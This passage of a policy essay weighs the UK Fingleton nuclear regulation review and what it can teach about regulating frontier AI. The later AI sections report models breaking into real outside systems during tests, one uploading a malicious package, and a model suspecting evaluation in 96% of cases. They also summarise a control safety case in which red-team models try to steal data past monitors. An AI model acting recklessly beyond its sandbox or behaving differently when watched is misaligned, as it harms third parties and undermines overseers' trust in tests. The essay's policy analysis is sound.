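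Ministers themselves point to another cause, the long gap between projects. Twenty-two years passed between the start-up of Sizewell B in 1995 and the start of work at Hinkley. In that time most of the skilled workforce retired, changed industry or went abroad, and the government says Britain is now paying to retrain people and rebuild its suppliers. A country that builds for half the price may have cheaper finance and experienced crews as well as lighter rules, so a comparison of national costs can't isolate the effect of regulation. A better test would compare one reactor design built in two countries and trace which extra costs came from regulators' demands.

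On the evidence so far, British nuclear regulation probably wastes hundreds of millions of pounds on a large project, which is enough to justify reform. But the taskforce has not shown that regulation is the main reason British reactors cost so much.

### Whether to build at all

Stirling and Johnstone also object that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. The taskforce treated that question as settled. MPs on the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee have since said they were persuaded of the need for more nuclear power, according to nuclear-news' *MPs Call For UK To End Uncertainty With New Nuclear Roadmap* (2026). Stephen Thomas, an emeritus professor of energy policy, disagrees and would cancel Sizewell C. In Policy Brief's *Sizewell C* (2026), he estimates that cancelling it would save electricity consumers £58–98 billion over the station's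 60-year life.

The alternatives to nuclear power matter even to someone who only wants proportionate rules. Ministers intend to let ONR consider climate, economic growth and national security in its decisions, but the climate benefit of a reactor depends on what Britain would build without it. Delaying a reactor does real damage if the alternative is a gas plant, but may do very little if it is a wind farm that could open sooner. An inspector weighing the benefits of nuclear power against a precaution would need the comparison that the taskforce left out.

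Stirling and Johnstone suspect that military needs are a less visible motive, because sustaining Britain's submarine-building base costs over £5 billion a year. The review, however, was open about covering the nuclear deterrent. If civil reactors are worth having partly because they keep skilled people available for submarines, ministers should count that benefit separately, so that electricity customers can see what they are paying for.

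The taskforce can also be criticised for drawing its members largely from the nuclear sector, although Fingleton blamed the industry for part of the cost, which a lobby group probably wouldn't have done. The imbalance matters most for the nature payment, because the taskforce had no ecologists to assess whether restoring habitat in one place can make up for damage in another.

Ministers have not corrected the imbalance in the panel that oversees the reforms. They want the panel to provide "continuity from the Taskforce". The energy department chairs it and is also responsible for getting reactors built. An independent chair would be better, because the panel is supposed to hold the government to account.

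### Independence

Sophie Bolt, general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, thinks cutting regulation will make the industry more dangerous. In Salisbury CND's *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026), she cites the accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima as the reason for the current rules and compares the British plans to Donald Trump's treatment of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The accidents justify strict rules on reactor safety, but they don't show that every existing rule prevents accidents. Her comparison with America raises the more difficult question of how far politicians should influence a safety regulator.

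Ministers say they will not interfere in individual decisions. In his steer, quoted in Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment*, Starmer asked regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping those decisions independent. Similarly, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee chooses the interest rate. If ministers publicly set a tolerable level of risk in advance, ONR could apply it independently, and voters would know whom to blame if the level was too high.

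The plan to let ONR consider growth, climate and security is a greater threat to its independence. Those aims could affect any decision, including whether to keep a reactor shut while engineers investigate a crack. An inspector who knows that ministers want the electricity would be under pressure when independence matters most. The government could reduce this danger by letting ONR consider the wider aims when it writes general guidance or sets priorities, but not when it decides how to handle an immediate hazard.

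### Supporters who want more

Some of the review's supporters doubt that better rules will be enough. Policy Exchange's *Realising the Fingleton Review* welcomes the government's response but criticises the lack of a plan for the finance, suppliers, skills and grid connections that a nuclear programme also needs. Without one, Policy Exchange expects the old delays and overruns to return in another form. It wants a powerful delivery body at the centre of government.

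The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee took a similar view in November 2026. In UK Parliament's *GB Energy-Nuclear must speed up delivery decisions with a new, higher target* (2026), the committee asked for more proportionate regulation, but also for a new national roadmap and faster progress on a site for burying waste. It criticised Sizewell C's financing for passing significant construction risk to consumers.

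That criticism bears directly on the taskforce's diagnosis. In her letter, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, Reeves asked regulators and industry to be efficient "as if they were in a competitive market". They don't face that competition, and the financing model makes the problem worse. When consumers bear much of the overrun risk, a developer has less reason to spend months arguing with an inspector about an unnecessary filter, even if the law allows it to.

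## What the review can and cannot teach about AI rules

Fingleton saw the same causes of cost and delay in other sectors, and wrote that his recommendations to the nuclear industry "may also have relevance" elsewhere. He also noted that some of the industry's problems come from hazards no other industry has.

The review discusses AI as a source of electricity demand and as a tool for engineers. The government expects AI data centres to need at least six gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the output of one Hinkley Point C reactor. Under Recommendation 41, government and industry would fund a programme to bring AI and other digital tools into nuclear safety work. Sellafield has helped to develop a computer-vision system for high-hazard work that could save more than £100 million. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* explains how regulators already try out such systems with companies in a "sandbox",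 where they work out together what would count as adequate assurance for a technology with little operating history. This regulation covers AI only inside nuclear sites, and Fingleton proposes nothing for the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

### Who uses nuclear experience, and for what

Hardly anyone has cited the review in an argument about AI rules. When the House of Lords debated a cross-sector AI bill on 4 June 2026, two peers compared AI with nuclear technology, but nobody mentioned the review (Hansard, 2026). Policy Exchange reported that Starmer promised to extend the taskforce's approach to "other infrastructure", but that does not obviously include AI models. Any lesson for frontier AI is therefore an inference that the taskforce has not endorsed.

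General comparisons with nuclear technology are much more common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons and treaties. A newer group, which Hatz calls "quite optimistic", deals with domestic safety regulation. These works recommend strong external oversight, risk thresholds fixed in advance and a duty on developers to prove that they stay below them. Hatz finished the survey in August 2025, three months before the taskforce reported. Hatz argues that nuclear history is also useful as a guide to what to avoid, and the Fingleton review is a good source of such warnings.

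Calls to copy nuclear practice grew in autumn 2026. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported that OpenAI's former safety lead wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for releases of frontier models. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also urged AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported the same call alongside a plea from Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, to balance regulation against opportunity.

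Redundancy can be expensive. The French reactor on which Hinkley Point C is based has two separate control and protection systems. To meet British expectations, designers added a third that does not use computers. It took over a decade to design, needed 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor unit and is part of the reason the buildings that house it have two extra floors. Fingleton puts the extra cost at hundreds of millions of pounds. The third system could survive a fault that disabled both computerised ones, so it adds some protection, but he does not estimate how much.

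Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that AI's demand for power is eroding nuclear safety. Fingleton did tell the Prime Minister that Britain could not be an "AI and technology superpower" without leading in advanced nuclear technology. But AI is a poor reason to hurry, because he expects nuclear output to fall as old stations close and to recover during the 2030s, too late for data centres that need power by 2030. The taskforce's main examples of waste, such as the fuel pool and the fish deterrent, have nothing to do with AI, so its case for reform does not depend on data centres.

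### What Britain has instead of a frontier AI law

The taskforce was trying to cut back sixty years of nuclear rules, whereas Britain has no statute on frontier AI. In 2022, the government told existing regulators to govern AI lightly, at the point where people use it (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). In 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

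No bill has followed. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered the Lords debate, said that regulators who know the sector where AI is used should still oversee most of it. Ministers had written to 19 such regulators in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Andy Burnham, now Prime Minister, has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

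Britain does have the AI Security Institute, a government unit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Lloyd told peers that it had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. But the institute relies on cooperation because, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, it cannot compel a developer to submit a model or fix a fault.

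Ritchie wants a single regulator for the most powerful models, with compulsory testing before release. The argument draws on banks, cars and aircraft and doesn't mention nuclear power. One of Ritchie's reasons is that if the government wants models to resist "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), it is more efficient to ask the few developers who know how to achieve this than the thousands of businesses that use the models and cannot change them.

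The taskforce's evidence supports this concern about overlapping regulators. At Winfrith, a reactor site in Dorset, a contractor had been removing asbestos for four years when a change of regulator meant its approved plan was withdrawn. The site operator had to obtain a licence that the contractor already held. The delay lasted a year and cost about £8.5 million, and the work did not change.

Britain also has only 36 licensed or authorised nuclear sites, so its nuclear regulators deal with a small number of expert organisations. A regulator of frontier AI developers would be in a similar position, but a regulator of all AI users would not. Lord Rees told the Lords that inspectors can find a bomb programme because it needs large, conspicuous facilities, but that cyber criminals are much harder to control.

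Ritchie's essay departs from the taskforce's approach by recommending two bodies with strict limits on what they share. Developers might stop confiding in the AI Security Institute if a regulator could use what they said against them. Having two bodies would recreate some of the fragmentation the taskforce wants to remove, but that is probably worth accepting while testing is voluntary. Once testing became mandatory, the regulator would need the results, and only information that companies volunteered would still need protection.

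*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI strategy, proposes the more cautious course of avoiding overregulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate well later. The taskforce's staffing findings support building that capacity. It found that shortages of experienced people make nuclear decisions overcautious, and that some regulators pay too little to recruit scientists. An AI regulator would have to hire from the same small pool of people as AI developers.

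### Would AI rules tighten in the same way?

The taskforce's account of how nuclear rules outgrew the risk can be arranged as a sequence:

1. Parliament imposes a broad duty to be safe.
2. Regulators write cautious guidance on how to meet it.
3. Companies treat the guidance as law.
4. Nobody challenges it.
5. Each extra precaution becomes the minimum for the next project.

Fingleton does not set out the argument in this form, and its application to AI below is not his.

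A frontier AI law would probably begin with a broad duty, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. Lord Holmes, who opened the Lords debate, asked for legislation based on principles and outcomes. Ritchie writes of models being "sufficiently resistant" to jailbreaks, and somebody would have to decide what is sufficient.

**Cautious guidance.** An AI regulator would expect blame for accidents, as a nuclear one does, but would have much less evidence to base its guidance on. Nuclear inspectors have an agreed unit of radiation dose, an estimate of the deaths each unit causes and decades of operating records, which allowed the taskforce to show that a filter achieved almost nothing. AI has no common unit of harm. Ritchie quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk, who puts the chance of "annihilation"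 at 20%. These are opinions that nobody can check against records. Musk's figure is 200,000 times the one-in-a-million benchmark behind ONR's dose objective, although the benchmark measures a yearly risk to one person and Musk was talking about everybody. It would be hard to write guidance that was too cautious if he is even roughly right, but most guidance would be too cautious if the true risk is tiny. AI regulators lack the measure of risk they would need to judge, as the taskforce did, that rules are disproportionate.

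Records of AI accidents are starting to accumulate. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

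Other developers had similar accidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that a Meta model entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's model entered the systems of three companies. These cases are too few to give a reliable accident rate, especially for the next model, which will have different abilities. But they support the nuclear practice of using independent barriers, since a single configuration error exposed outside systems in Anthropic's tests.

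**Guidance treated as law.** The European Union already has guidance that works almost like law. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written for AI systems and fits the underlying models badly. The European Commission's guidelines therefore state that it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or its infrastructure as serious incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the guidelines carry weight because the Commission alone enforces the rules for models. A developer would be unwise to ignore them. This extension is sensible, since a stolen model could do great damage, but the Commission could also use guidelines to add an unnecessary demand.

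The comparison with nuclear power largely fails on companies' willingness to challenge regulators. The taskforce blames nuclear operators' silence partly on weak competition. AI developers compete hard, and one can lose its lead through a few weeks' delay, so they have strong reasons to object to a slow regulator. But Lord Young warned peers that large companies can afford compliance departments, so red tape may protect them from smaller rivals. Some might then support unnecessarily strict rules.

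Competition also creates a danger that the review gives less attention. Fingleton warns that when managers stress deadlines and costs without giving priority to safety, staff may deliver on time without fully understanding the hazard. AI companies seem more likely to fail in this way than by being too patient. He wants ONR and the Environment Agency each to have someone who challenges decisions that are too conservative, but in an AI regulator that person should also challenge decisions that are too lenient.

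**Standards that only rise.** Nuclear hazards change slowly, so it is suspicious when a regulator tightens a target without new evidence of risk. AI's abilities grow quickly, and safety standards should rise with them. Two years ago, Ritchie writes, the best systems could barely search the web independently, and Anthropic's Mythos has since found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. But tests would be wasteful if they stayed compulsory after they stopped being informative, for instance because models with the same abilities were already in wide use. Parliament could guard against this by giving every required test an expiry date, so that the regulator had to justify renewing it.

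### Safety cases for AI

Some AI researchers want developers to write safety cases, which would be an obvious way to meet the duty of proof that Hatz describes.

In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak and colleagues imagine a company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent will not leak sensitive information. A "red team", whose job is to attack the company's defences, builds models that deliberately try to steal data in an imitation of the real workplace. The developers then measure how well monitoring and other controls stop these models. The argument depends on three claims: the red team drew out the models' full abilities, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developers were conservative in using the test results to predict leaks in real use.

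An engineer can remember those claims and look for evidence against them. The taskforce found that this is no longer possible with many nuclear safety cases, which have become so long that readers cannot "see the wood for the trees". Consultants who profit from complexity help to write and assess them. AI could make the problem worse, because a developer can use a model to generate thousands of pages at almost no cost, and the regulator then has to read them. Fingleton hopes AI will simplify safety cases, but it will do so only if regulators insist on short ones.

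The 2026 break-ins illustrate this. A safety case for Anthropic's tests would have relied on the claim that the models could not reach the internet. Making one person responsible for checking that claim before every run would probably have helped more than a long chapter on the models' intentions.

AI safety cases also face a difficulty that nuclear engineers mostly avoid, because an AI model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, and more results from the same kind of test will not help much.

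Nuclear companies usually review a safety case every ten years, while AI developers release new models every few months. If an AI model's safety case took a year to approve, many customers would have replaced the model by then.

### A worked example: testing before release

The taskforce wrote the six-factor proportionality test in Recommendation 8 for physical hazards. The following AI example uses invented figures, and the taskforce has proposed nothing like it. Suppose Parliament required developers to give every new frontier model to a public body for four weeks of testing before release.

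| Factor | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the hazard | Models can find software flaws and have broken into real systems | Agreement on how far they could help to make biological weapons or escape human control |
| Likelihood | Several incidents during tests | A rate of serious harm from released models |
| Severity and number of people affected | Possible harms range from one company's stolen data to a pandemic | An agreed way to weigh the extreme cases |
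| Cost, time and difficulty | Four weeks, plus testers and computing | The developer's lost income |
| Official guidance | Most frontier developers have accepted voluntary principles that include testing before release | A government definition of tolerable risk from AI |
| Effect on desirable activities | The rule delays a model without banning it | What users lose by waiting, including people who would use the model to repair software |

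The gaps can change whether testing is worthwhile. If testing costs £10 million and could prevent a £10 billion accident, it is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 1 in 1,000. Under the existing gross disproportion test, with a factor of 10, a reduction of 1 in 10,000 would be enough. If the accident would cost only £100 million, the reduction has to be 1 in 10, or 1 in 100 with the factor. The cost of testing is just as uncertain. A company with the leading model might lose £1 billion if testing delayed it by four weeks, and testing would then have to lower the chance of the £10 billion accident by 1 in 10 to be worthwhile without the factor.

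The six factors are enough to judge a modest version of the rule, in which the public body tests each model while the developer is still running its own checks. This would cause little or no delay. Most developers have already agreed to test before release, so a legal requirement would add little to their work, and it would also bind any company that refused. Even a small reduction in risk would justify that burden. The law would also have to cover the testers' own precautions, because a badly isolated test can cause the kind of harm it is meant to detect.

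The factors cannot determine whether the public body should be able to hold a finished model for four weeks, or what result should stop its release. Both depend on how much risk the public should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The taskforce thought ministers should make that judgement for nuclear power, but ministers missed their own deadline for making it, even though they had far better evidence of the risk than exists for AI.
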